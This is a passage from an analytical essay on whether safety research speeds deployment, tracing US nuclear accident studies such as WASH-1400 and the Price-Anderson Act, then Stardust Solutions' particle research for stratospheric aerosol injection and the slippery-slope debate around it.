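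The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor operated, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. At that rate, a reactor would kill an average of 0.0034 people a year. The low average did not reassure companies that could lose everything in one accident. Walker reports that General Electric threatened to stop building the Dresden plant for an Illinois electricity company unless Congress provided insurance, and that Consolidated Edison said it wouldn't load fuel at Indian Point.

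Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers and capped the industry's liability at the total. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that the act was meant to remove a barrier to private investment as well as to guarantee money for victims.

The liability limit was only 8% of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure more or less arbitrarily rather than deriving it from the study. The companies wanted insurance whatever the study found, and Congress would probably have passed a similar law without the study. Still, such an alarming estimate could have been a reason to build fewer reactors. Congress instead moved much of the financial risk from the companies to taxpayers and possible victims, which weakened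 one of the industry's reasons for caution.

### The study the AEC didn't publish

Opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted WASH-740, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update it. The update backfired because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material, which raised the worst-case estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

The AEC hoped that a low probability would put this number in context, and it hired Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. Reactors had been operating for so little time that the firm could rule out only rates higher than one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, so a country with 1,000 reactors might have two a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not release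 the update.

Reactor manufacturers also gave very low estimates of accident risk. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safeguards committee, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down when something went wrong. Each plant had a disturbance that required a shutdown about once a year, and Epler estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. General Electric put the chance of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for causes that could disable several backups at once, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing defect. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". All four American manufacturers still maintained that the accident wasn't credible,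 which would have freed them from designing for it.

### How fault trees and event trees work

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a far more ambitious study. The study, which became known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of an accident by combining two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

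Suppose that a small pipe in a reactor leaks once in 100 years of operation. The event tree branches according to whether the emergency cooling works. If it doesn't, the core melts, and the tree branches again according to whether the containment holds.

The analyst then needs a fault tree to find the probability that the emergency cooling fails. Say that the system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one valve that both pumps depend on. Cooling fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps break down. If the valve sticks one time in 1,000, and each pump independently fails one time in 50, the probability of failure is

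0.001 + (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.0014.

Multiplying by the chance of a leak gives 0.01 × 0.0014 = 0.000014 core melts a year, or about one every 71,000 years. If the containment fails in one melt out of ten, a large release of radioactive material happens about once every 710,000 years.

But the analyst may have left out operator error. If operators misread their instruments and switch off both pumps in one leak out of 100, the probability that cooling fails is 0.0114, and the core melts about once in 8,800 years, eight times as often as the analyst estimated. The second pump adds little protection against this mistake because the mistake disables both pumps.

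The same method shows why small leaks can be a bigger danger than large ones. If the plant's largest pipe breaks only once in 10,000 years, and the same cooling system has to handle the break, small leaks cause a hundred times as many core melts as large breaks.

### What the AEC hoped for and what Rasmussen found

Hanauer had doubts about the project from the start. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote in 1972. He and Saul Levine, who ran the study day to day, wanted a tool that would help regulators find weak points in reactors.

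The AEC's leaders were more interested in public opinion. Its general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740, and its chairman, James Schlesinger, expected it to show that existing designs were much more cautious than necessary. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, had a section added that compared nuclear risks with everyday ones such as driving and flying. He also feared what the study might find. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he joked at a meeting in January 1973.

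Rasmussen won the commissioners over that May, when he had done hardly any work on the fault trees, with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects would happen once in a million years of operation. The draft, which came out in August 1974, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one left out melts that did little harm. But people at the AEC had long treated any core melt as a one-in-a-million event, and Wellock describes the new number as a revelation even to Rasmussen. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safeguards at once, rather than the sudden break of a large pipe.

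If each reactor has a one in 17,000 chance of a core melt each year, a country with 100 reactors should expect a melt about once in 170 years, and a country with 1,000 reactors about once in 17 years. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one melt is 16% with 100 reactors and 83% with 1,000.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version of WASH-1400, was reassuring because it found that most core melts would hurt few people outside the plant. Its executive summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. The summary's graphs ranked the risk from 100 nuclear plants far below that from fires, dam failures and air crashes, but they counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers.

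The worst case in Rasmussen's study was no milder than the one in WASH-740. *All About Meltdowns*, a guide to the study by the campaign group CCNR, lists 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over the following decades and $14 billion in property damage. Rasmussen had told Congress in September 1973 that WASH-740's worst case was "far from reality", but his own study estimated almost the same number of early deaths. The argument that reactors were safe therefore depended on how unlikely such an accident was.

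### A liability bill that had to wait for the study

The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in August 1977. Companies planned their plants years ahead and wanted to know much sooner whether they would be insured, so in March 1974 the AEC sent Congress a bill to extend the Act. Some members objected to extending the limit on liability before independent experts had evaluated Rasmussen's work, and twenty senators agreed.

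To satisfy them, Congress added a condition, section 12. The extension would take effect only after the Joint Committee had sent Congress a review of the study, and Congress would then have 30 days to cancel the extension. The White House file prepared for President Gerald Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), records the AEC's view that the bill couldn't have passed without this condition.

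Rasmussen had already testified to Congress in May 1974 that the existing liability limit of $560 million "will cover all combinations of circumstances which can reasonably be considered credible". The Joint Committee also reported his assurance that a core melt would probably do no more damage than a major airliner crash. But the limit was only 4% of the property damage in his study's worst case, so his testimony was defensible only if Congress was willing to ignore that case as too unlikely.

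The AEC urged Ford to sign the bill. The Justice Department and the White House budget office recommended a veto, because the president would be approving a law that Congress hadn't finished deciding on. Ford vetoed the bill on those constitutional grounds in October 1974, adding that he would gladly have approved the rest of it. Congress passed a new extension in December 1975, two months after the NRC published the final study. The extension kept the limit until 1987 and gradually replaced the government's cover with contributions of up to $5 million per reactor, which owners would pay after an accident at any plant.

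This is the most direct link in the nuclear record between an accident study and deployment. Ford's advisers thought that without the law, the threat of huge claims would be "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to nuclear growth. Supporters of the law used Rasmussen's results to defend it, while critics used the lack of a finished study to delay it. It is harder to show that the study changed the outcome, because the Joint Committee considered section 12 unnecessary and Congress had renewed the law in 1965 without any reassuring study.

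### Most orders came before the study

If WASH-1400 had set off an expansion, reactor orders should have risen afterward. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists how many reactors American companies and government agencies ordered and cancelled each year. The table groups these numbers by period and shows them alongside the accident studies.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Accident studies |
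|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | WASH-740 published, 1957 |
| 1965–1967 | 56 | 0 | Update of WASH-740 withheld |
| 1968–1971 | 60 | 0 | None |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | WASH-1400 begun, 1972; draft, August 1974 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | Final WASH-1400, October 1975 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | NRC withdraws part of its support, January 1979 |

Companies had placed 95% of all their orders by the end of 1974. Only nine came after 1975, and none after 1978.

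The boom had commercial causes. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, and won the contract over makers of coal-fired plants. Westinghouse responded with similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but convinced buyers that nuclear power could compete with coal. Walker adds that utilities expected larger plants to produce cheaper electricity, that they could now sell surplus power to one another, and that concern about air pollution was making coal less attractive.

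Bad news about accidents didn't end the boom either. In 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the update of WASH-740, and the AEC decided it had to release the document. Companies still ordered 42 reactors that year, more than in any other year. They may have expected Rasmussen to contradict the update, since he told Congress in September that his results would be "fairly favorable". But the order figures show little sign that buyers paid much attention to either study.

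The collapse began in the second half of 1974, just as the reassuring draft came out. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, companies postponed about half of all nuclear projects in those months because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined why companies had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, using regulators' decisions and the companies' own explanations. Many cancellations had several causes. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half of the 100 cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, changing regulation to 37, the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18, and a state's refusal of permission to 6. Around 1970 the industry expected peak demand to grow by 7% or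 more a year, enough to double in ten years, but by 1981 its regional forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year.

Slower growth in demand can't be the whole explanation, because companies cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same period. Nuclear plants took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable budgets. Safety findings caused some of that unpredictability, because experience with working reactors kept revealing problems that regulators then required companies to fix. The Energy Information Administration didn't consider regulation a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but it found that regulatory changes could raise costs and lengthen construction until the plant was no longer worth building. In this way, learning more about reactor safety probably reduced the number of reactors.

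WASH-1400 may have been more useful to plants that companies had already ordered. A 1971 court ruling required the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in each plant's environmental review. The AEC left out the most severe accidents as too improbable, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed it to justify this. The AEC then added a statement to its reviews that Rasmussen's study would address the question. Between 1974 and 1978 regulators issued 32 full-power licences, and the number of licensed reactors rose from 42 to 70. The promise of a study may have spared some of these plants a delay, but the EPA had no power to force the AEC to analyse the most severe accidents, so the plants would probably have opened anyway.

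### The NRC withdraws part of its support

The NRC called the final study "a soundly based and impressive work". Some official reviewers agreed with its main conclusion. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, told Rasmussen that his staff thought some estimates of harm were optimistic but still considered the risk very low. An Australian review, *Nuclear reactor safety, a review of the Rasmussen report (WASH-1400)*, also found shortcomings but accepted the conclusion.

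Other critics were much harsher. Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC about the executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a panel under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. The panel reported a year later that the summary described the study poorly and made reactors look safer, relative to other risks, than the evidence justified. It also found that Rasmussen's team had evaded some valid criticism of the draft.

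The panel couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had said that the true probabilities might be up to five times higher or lower than its estimates. For a core melt, that meant a chance of between one in 3,400 and one in 85,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, there would be one melt every 34 to 850 years on average. The panel thought the real range was wider because the team often had too little data and couldn't quantify failures with a shared cause.

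In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress that the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could still use fault trees and event trees to compare designs or to decide which problems to work on first, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

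By then the study had also failed as public relations. Wellock writes that support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s and that numerical comparisons of risk didn't persuade people. Any false assurance in the summary could have done little to increase reactor sales, because companies had almost stopped buying reactors before the final version appeared.

### The warning about small leaks

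The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks after the NRC announced its new policy. Cooling water leaked through a stuck valve while operators turned down the emergency supply, so the accident combined two of the main dangers that Rasmussen and Levine had identified in 1974. General Electric had argued earlier, in the debate over core melts that began in 1966, that the AEC was neglecting small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

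American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. If each reactor's chance of a core melt was one in 17,000 per year, the chance of a melt within that time was about 3%. A single accident can't establish a rate, and the industry may have been unlucky, but the accident is a reason to suspect the estimate was too low.

After the accident, the NRC wrote the study's findings about small leaks and human error into its regulations. The findings had been available for more than four years. The study had found dangers that engineers had overlooked, as its working-level supporters wanted, but finding them couldn't make any plant safer until someone changed the equipment or retrained the operators. The dispute over the summary may have made those changes harder by drawing attention to whether the overall risk was acceptable and away from the particular weaknesses the team had found.

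### Deaths from coal

An accident study that led companies to build more reactors could still have saved lives if those reactors replaced coal-fired plants. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that air pollution from coal plants in Europe killed about 25 people, with a range from 6 to 98, for each terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) used similar rates and concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

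American reactors generated 764 terawatt-hours in 2003. Producing the same electricity from coal would have killed about 19,000 people at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about 4,600 at the lowest rate. Reactor accidents would kill fewer people even under very pessimistic assumptions. If each of 100 reactors had a one in 17,000 chance of a core melt every year, and every melt caused the 48,300 deaths of WASH-1400's worst case, the average would be about 280 deaths a year. If melts were ten times as likely, it would be 2,800, still below the lowest figure for coal.

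This comparison assumes that every reactor replaced coal. That is reasonable for many plants from the 1960s, when companies often chose directly between the two, but less so for later plants. The Energy Information Administration expected in 1983 that finishing the cancelled reactors would mainly save oil and natural gas, and gas causes far fewer deaths from air pollution than coal. With demand growing so slowly, some of the electricity would have been surplus. The death rates are also uncertain because researchers infer them from statistical links between pollution and mortality. The rates depend on how many people live downwind and how well a plant filters its smoke.

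People may reasonably accept a somewhat higher average toll to avoid a single accident that could empty a region for decades. But coal's average toll is so much higher than nuclear power's that they would have to care a great deal about avoiding such an accident to prefer coal.

We can credit the accident studies with these saved lives only to the extent that companies built reactors because of them, and the order figures suggest that there were few such reactors. The same standard applies to safety findings that discouraged construction. If a company gave up a reactor because of new safety requirements and burned coal instead, the total should also include the deaths caused by the smoke.

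## Research on less harmful particles for solar geoengineering

American companies had placed nearly all their reactor orders before Rasmussen's team finished its accident study. By contrast, scientists are studying the dangers of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), and looking for materials that avoid them, before anyone has used it to cool the planet. If safety research makes deployment easier, early signs should be visible here, though nobody can yet check a prediction against the outcome.

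### Why scientists want to replace sulfate

Most proposals for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) imitate large volcanic eruptions, which throw sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. There the gas turns into droplets of sulfuric acid, known as sulfate, that reflect sunlight. Scientists know a good deal about sulfate because they observed its effects after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. It has two serious side effects.

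One harm from sulfate droplets is damage to the ozone layer. The stratosphere still contains chlorine from the refrigerants and spray-can gases that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Most of this chlorine is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't attack ozone. But the two compounds can react on the surface of a droplet and release chlorine gas. Sunlight splits the gas into atoms, and a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another compound captures it. Reactions on the droplets also use up nitrogen oxides, which would otherwise help keep chlorine in its harmless forms.

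Sulfate's other side effect is that it warms the stratosphere by absorbing some of the infrared radiation that rises from the Earth. This warming alters winds there and lets in more water vapour from below, which destroys more ozone and cancels a little of the cooling at the surface. It may also disturb rainfall. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) lists a paper from June on how materials that absorb less radiation could reduce the harm to the water cycle.

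### Calcite and the missing measurements

In 2016 the physicist David Keith and colleagues proposed using calcite, the mineral that makes up most limestone. Calcite is alkaline, so they expected it to neutralise acids in the stratosphere and bind chlorine in solid salts. In their model, adding 2.1 million tonnes of calcite a year offset 1 watt per square metre of warming, roughly a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. It also thickened the ozone layer by 3.8% and heated the lower stratosphere about a tenth as much as sulfate would for the same cooling.

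The reaction rates in that model were assumptions. In 2020 Dai and colleagues, including Keith, published laboratory measurements of several of them and found that calcite took up acid much more slowly once its surface had aged. They then simulated one injection scenario with both sets of rates. Ozone increased by up to 27% with the assumed rates and decreased by up to 3% with the measured ones. Calcite could still turn out to be better than sulfate, but the results no longer supported the idea, proposed four years earlier, that it would repair the ozone layer.

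The effects of alumina (aluminium oxide) are even less certain. Sandro Vattioni, an atmospheric scientist at ETH Zurich, and colleagues estimated in 2023 that injecting 5 million tonnes a year could destroy between almost none and 9% of the world's ozone. The upper figure is more than twice the loss that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans has caused. The range is wide because the few existing experiments left the rate of the main chlorine reaction uncertain by a factor of almost 100. In 2025, Vattioni's group compared several solid materials with sulfur dioxide and again found possible advantages and great uncertainty.

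### Stardust Solutions

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli startup, is trying to turn this research into a product. It has raised $75 million since 2023, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). Its investors are betting that governments may one day pay it to spray millions of tonnes of particles into the stratosphere. In a 2023 presentation for investors, Stardust envisaged full-scale global deployment as early as 2035 and revenues of about $1.5 billion a year. It has since said that the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

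According to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026), the company's leaders have consistently said they would allow its technology to be used only if a national government judged it safe and necessary to prevent extreme warming. That leaves open what say other governments would have, even though the particles would spread around the world.

In April 2026 Stardust published a 14-page white paper on safety requirements for SAI. The paper called for materials that are safe for people and the environment, systems that operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring. In a letter sent the same week, Stardust (2026) wrote that discussion had so far focused on whether to research the technology at all, and that "the question should shift" to what a safe and responsible version would look like.

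Several experts objected to a company writing its own rules. SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, collected reactions in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, pointed out that nobody independent could verify Stardust's principles while its particle remained secret. Marianna Linz, head of research at the nonprofit Reflective, found many of the requirements reasonable but some of the thresholds arbitrary.

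When Stardust revealed the particle in May, its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said that governments would consider the technology only if the company "proved it to be safe, practical, and controllable" (quoted by Hiar). Wei Dai similarly predicts that solving the AI problems decision-makers can see will bring deployment forward, but Dai means this as a warning, whereas Stardust treats it as a business plan. Yedvab may be wrong about what governments want, but the statement is good evidence that at least one organisation does safety research partly to make deployment possible.

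### Two particles and a trade-off

On 14 May 2026 Stardust released seven papers, none yet peer reviewed. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reproduces the abstracts. The company's first particle is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, about half a micron across. The second, still under development, has a core of calcium carbonate inside a silica shell.

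Lostier and colleagues exposed calcite, alumina, quartz and amorphous silica to gases found in the stratosphere. At stratospheric concentrations, hydrogen chloride covered the largest share of the surface on calcite and the smallest on amorphous silica, a 10,000-fold difference. They estimated that amorphous silica would destroy much less ozone than calcite or alumina, using the amount of hydrogen chloride on the surface as a stand-in for the rate of the reaction that leads to ozone loss.

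In *Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection*, Lederer, Wygoda and colleagues (2026) modeled calcite as heating the stratosphere about a tenth as much as silica. Three of the four researchers work for Stardust and the fourth advises it. In Keith's 2016 model, calcite's heating was about a tenth of sulfate's. The two ratios come from different models and can't be combined exactly, but together they give little reason to expect pure silica to heat the stratosphere much less than sulfate does. The silica particle therefore mainly addresses ozone, and Stardust would need the second particle, which isn't ready, to address both ozone and heating.

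Other papers in the set are about making deployment practical. With a hydrophobic coating, between 50% and 85% of the silica came out of a sprayer as separate fine particles, up from 10%. A manufacturing study found no fundamental obstacle to expanding production from 100 tonnes a year to 250,000 tonnes within about five years, and to a million tonnes two years later. Reflecting 1% of sunlight would take about 10 million tonnes a year. At the study's estimate of $5 a kilogram, the powder alone would cost $50 billion a year.

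Research of this kind would bring deployment closer even if silica were no safer than sulfate. It also makes the effect of the safety work hard to isolate, because a government that bought the particles might be responding to their safety, their price or the availability of a complete system.

### Are the new particles safer?

In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, Keith, who led the original calcite proposal, praised the work on coatings but saw no reason to believe that the new particles would be less risky than sulfate. He said that sulfate's direct health risks are surprisingly small in the early phases of deployment, and that the new material would bring a greater risk of unpleasant surprises because scientists know so much less about it. He thought it would be very hard to make a rational case, based on risk, for starting with anything except sulfate.

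Vattioni told SRM360 that alternative materials are attractive mainly because they might heat the stratosphere less, but that Stardust had concentrated on surface chemistry, which is not among sulfate's most critical drawbacks. Scientists needed decades of international research to work out how natural sulfate affects ozone. Vattioni expected studying a particle that doesn't occur in the stratosphere to take a similar effort, and didn't think a for-profit company should lead it.

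Ali Akherati, who models aerosols at Reflective, made two criticisms of the chemistry. He said Stardust had taken its measurements at room temperature, which is hard to reconcile with the company's paper on engineered silica, whose abstract describes low temperatures like those of the lower stratosphere. His more damaging criticism is that sulfuric acid, which is always present in the stratosphere, would condense onto the particles and make their surfaces behave like sulfate, with the same effect on ozone. If Akherati is right, a laboratory test on clean particles can't show how they would behave after months in the air.

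The modelling paper by Lederer and colleagues went through public peer review. One reviewer, who admitted moral qualms about Stardust, recommended rejection. The model leaves out chemistry and doesn't let heat from the particles change winds or water vapour. The reviewer also objected that the paper gave no evidence that the particles wouldn't react in the stratosphere, didn't compare its results with studies of sulfate, and ignored silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica. The silicosis objection is weaker than it sounds, because the dust known for causing the disease is crystalline. Hiar reports that, according to the World Health Organization's cancer agency, amorphous silica isn't known to endanger people at low doses.

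An anonymous reviewer was far more favourable, rating the paper's scientific merit as high and asking only for minor revisions. The reviewer still wanted a warning added about the heating results, because the team hadn't checked them against a more detailed calculation. The team had also validated its treatment of how particles scatter light for only three of the model's eight clump sizes. Lederer replied to all the reviews by mid-August.

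Stardust's papers have made its claims easier to check than they were when the company required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements. Checks so far haven't shown that either particle is safer than sulfate.

Finding a particle that seems less harmful could raise expected harm by making deployment more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody deploys sulfate, and that this would do 100 units of damage. Expected harm is then 10. Now suppose a new particle seems to halve the damage, which raises the chance of deployment to 15%. If the particle does halve the damage, expected harm falls to 7.5. If it is no better than sulfate, expected harm rises to 15. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect 11.25, slightly more than the original 10. These figures leave out the climate damage that deployment might prevent, which could easily be larger than the harm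 it causes.

### Developments since May

Stardust had planned to draw stratospheric air into a jet and test its particles inside, without releasing them. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a list of outdoor experiments, later reporting indicates that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. Stardust told SRM360 that it had only checked measuring equipment in its earlier outdoor work, using materials such as the white smoke used in air shows.

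Solar geoengineering researchers have grown more confident. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October that drew more than 250 people from six continents. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of such research. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published on 3 December, Waxman, Yahav and colleagues (2026) argue that engineered particles can help to build the measuring tools that any decision about deployment would need. The same four people wrote Stardust's policy paper. By their argument, the particle that Stardust first presented as a safer material is useful even to governments that haven't decided whether they want it.

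### The argument that research leads to deployment

Some philosophers and lawyers think this sort of momentum is a reason not to start SAI research. Opponents often argue that research will lead to deployment and that deployment would be wrong. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, doubts both premises. Serious moral reasons against deployment may not be decisive in every future, and we can hardly weigh them without knowing what SAI would do.

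Callies offers two examples against the claim that research leads to deployment. Only about one in nine drug compounds goes from research into development. South Africa built working nuclear weapons, then dismantled them without using them, so even a finished technology can go unused.

The examples show that research doesn't make deployment inevitable. They don't show that it leaves the probability of deployment unchanged, and an increase far short of certainty would be enough to worry about. Hardly any drug reaches patients without research, so research on a compound raises its chance of use from almost nothing to something appreciable. Drug regulators can also stop a dangerous compound, whereas Callies notes that no body oversaw geoengineering research in 2019. Callies proposes creating such checks, for example a regulator whose approval scientists would need at each step from laboratory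 to field trial, or a second team of scientists paid to find faults in the first team's design.

Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, revises the slippery slope argument so that it no longer depends on research inevitably leading to deployment. Andow worries that research might create institutions whose decisions take too little account of moral reasons against deployment. Scientists want their projects to continue, and people like to justify money they have already spent. Andow argues that if there is a credible threat of this ending in catastrophe, precaution requires not starting a serious research programme without effective regulation. On this view, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) should have asked whether the threat was credible, rather than reporting "low agreement" among experts about whether research creates a slippery slope.

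Andow's version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Momentum toward deployment is justified if governments become more willing to use a particle because research shows it is safe, but not if they would have gone ahead after bad results too. A precautionary principle also applies to the decision not to do research, since Legal Planet warns that a desperate government might deploy SAI anyway. Andow doesn't say how to choose between the threats of unjustified momentum and deployment without research.

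In *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, Tang (2023) describes five ways research could lead to deployment. Research could lower costs and leave people reluctant to abandon what they have paid for, make the technology seem normal and legitimate, shift power towards groups that favour it, create hype, or advance development in small steps. Tang considers these processes currently unlikely but too unpredictable to rule out.

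Stardust shows at least a hint of each. It has investors to repay and a plan for cheaper powder, and it has asked people in its letter to stop debating whether research should happen. Craig Segall, a former deputy head of California's air-pollution regulator, told SRM360 that companies like Stardust are positioning themselves as future government contractors, which would give them a reason to lobby. Keith worries that the company will oversell. As far as the public record shows, none of this has yet changed any government's decision about deployment, so the evidence covers only the early steps from research to deployment.

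Small steps towards deployment are a concern outside the company too. Reflective's *Scientific Advisory Board: 2024 Meeting Report* recommends beginning some slow preparatory work so that deployment would be available if somebody chose it. It adds that a responsible deployment would grow over decades, so that scientists could resolve some uncertainties early on, while the cooling was still too small to affect the climate. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves some of the safety research until after the decision it was supposed to inform. By then, aircraft, factories and staff would already be in place, making it harder to decide against deployment.

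### Research that cooled interest

Supporters of research reply that it often exposes problems. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, point to ocean iron fertilisation, a proposal to add iron to the sea so that algae would grow and carry carbon into deep water. In 1988 it looked like a possible answer to global warming. After more than a dozen field experiments, scientists doubted that it stored much carbon and worried about its side effects, and policymakers turned to other methods. In a later study, all the experts favoured using a mix of carbon-removal methods, but fewer than 10% wanted to include iron fertilisation.

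Iron fertilisation is the best example on either side of the debate, because it went from early enthusiasm through outdoor tests to a loss of interest. It also fits Andow's test, since the people in charge responded to bad results. Calcite is a smaller example of the same pattern. But iron fertilisation failed partly because it didn't work well. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) almost certainly would cool the planet, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did, so decision-makers would have to weigh bad news about its side effects against a large benefit.

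Bodansky and Parker's second example, Britain, is now less convincing than their first. The British government received a detailed report on geoengineering from the Royal Society in 2009, funded three research projects on solar geoengineering, and let them end in 2014 without renewing them. Meanwhile, the country's emissions fell by more than 30%. Bodansky and Parker took this as evidence that there was no slippery slope. But Britain has since returned to the subject through ARIA, its agency for high-risk research. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes an ARIA project, due to run from 2026 to 2028, in which a balloon will carry mineral dust to the stratosphere in a box and bring it back for analysis. The gap of several years was evidently too short to show that interest had ended permanently. The new project is still a long way from deployment, however,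 and it may well show that some minerals deteriorate in the stratosphere.

Outdoor research has also proved easy to stop. Bodansky and Parker report that activists and Indigenous groups forced the postponement of a 2021 Harvard experiment in Sweden that would have released a tiny quantity of particles. Harvard later abandoned the experiment. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously in 2024 to halt a test that sprayed salt water into the air to study cloud brightening. If research had strong momentum, these projects should have survived. But opponents stopped them before they could produce much evidence, so the cancellations don't show that anyone would heed a bad result.

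Blocking open research may have shifted the work to private companies. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, told SRM360 that companies have moved into a gap left by the US government's failure to fund the field. Stardust raised its money after the Swedish experiment had stalled, which fits this explanation, but its investors might have backed a proprietary particle anyway.

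On 12 May 2026, two days before Stardust released its papers, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Solar Radiation Modification*, a working paper summarising the science of solar geoengineering, which it calls solar radiation modification (SRM). The paper finds that the current state of knowledge "does not support SRM as a viable climate response" and describes SAI as deeply uncertain despite growing scientific attention. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), a response from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, the campaign against deployment, welcomes the paper's openness about the limits of climate models and about the concentration of research in a few rich countries.

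Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*, reports that some other experts thought the paper's title overstated its findings and could discourage research, particularly in poorer countries. The paper does show that research can produce arguments against deployment as readily as for it. But UNEP can't forbid anyone to deploy SAI, and people can respond to a finding that the evidence is insufficient by calling for scientists to collect more. Gruener (2026) makes this argument in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, which introduces a list of 45 research activities intended to establish whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly or should rule it out.

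### What surveys can add

One way safer particles could make deployment more likely is by increasing public support. Researchers could test the effect on support directly by having people read about SAI, telling half of them that it damages ozone and the other half that new particles avoid this, and then asking everyone whether they would support its use. With 750 people reading each version, researchers could measure the difference in support to within about five percentage points.

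Bodansky and Parker cite an experiment in which researchers led by Dan Kahan at Yale gave some of 3,000 people in the United States and England information about geoengineering, and others information about limiting pollution. Those who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change. Bodansky and Parker say that other studies found the same in Germany and Sweden. These results bear on the fear that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions, which is separate from whether research makes deployment more likely. People who become more worried about the climate could become more willing to deploy SAI for that reason.

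In a British online experiment, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found that participants were more likely to support geoengineering when it was described by comparison with natural processes. This suggests that reassuring language can raise support even when the technology is unchanged. Stardust's materials could easily be described in this way, since amorphous silica is in food and calcium carbonate is in eggshells. But a comparison with nature may appeal to people for reasons unrelated to safety, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about how they would respond to evidence of less ozone loss.

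In a British public dialogue, which Geoengineering News summarises, 52 people spent over 17 hours hearing from specialists and discussing the research. They supported more research, especially computer modelling, but had clear concerns about deployment. So people can welcome research without wanting the technology, at least while its use seems remote. With 52 participants, any percentage would be uncertain by about 14 points even if organisers had picked them at random, and no comparison group heard about a safer particle.

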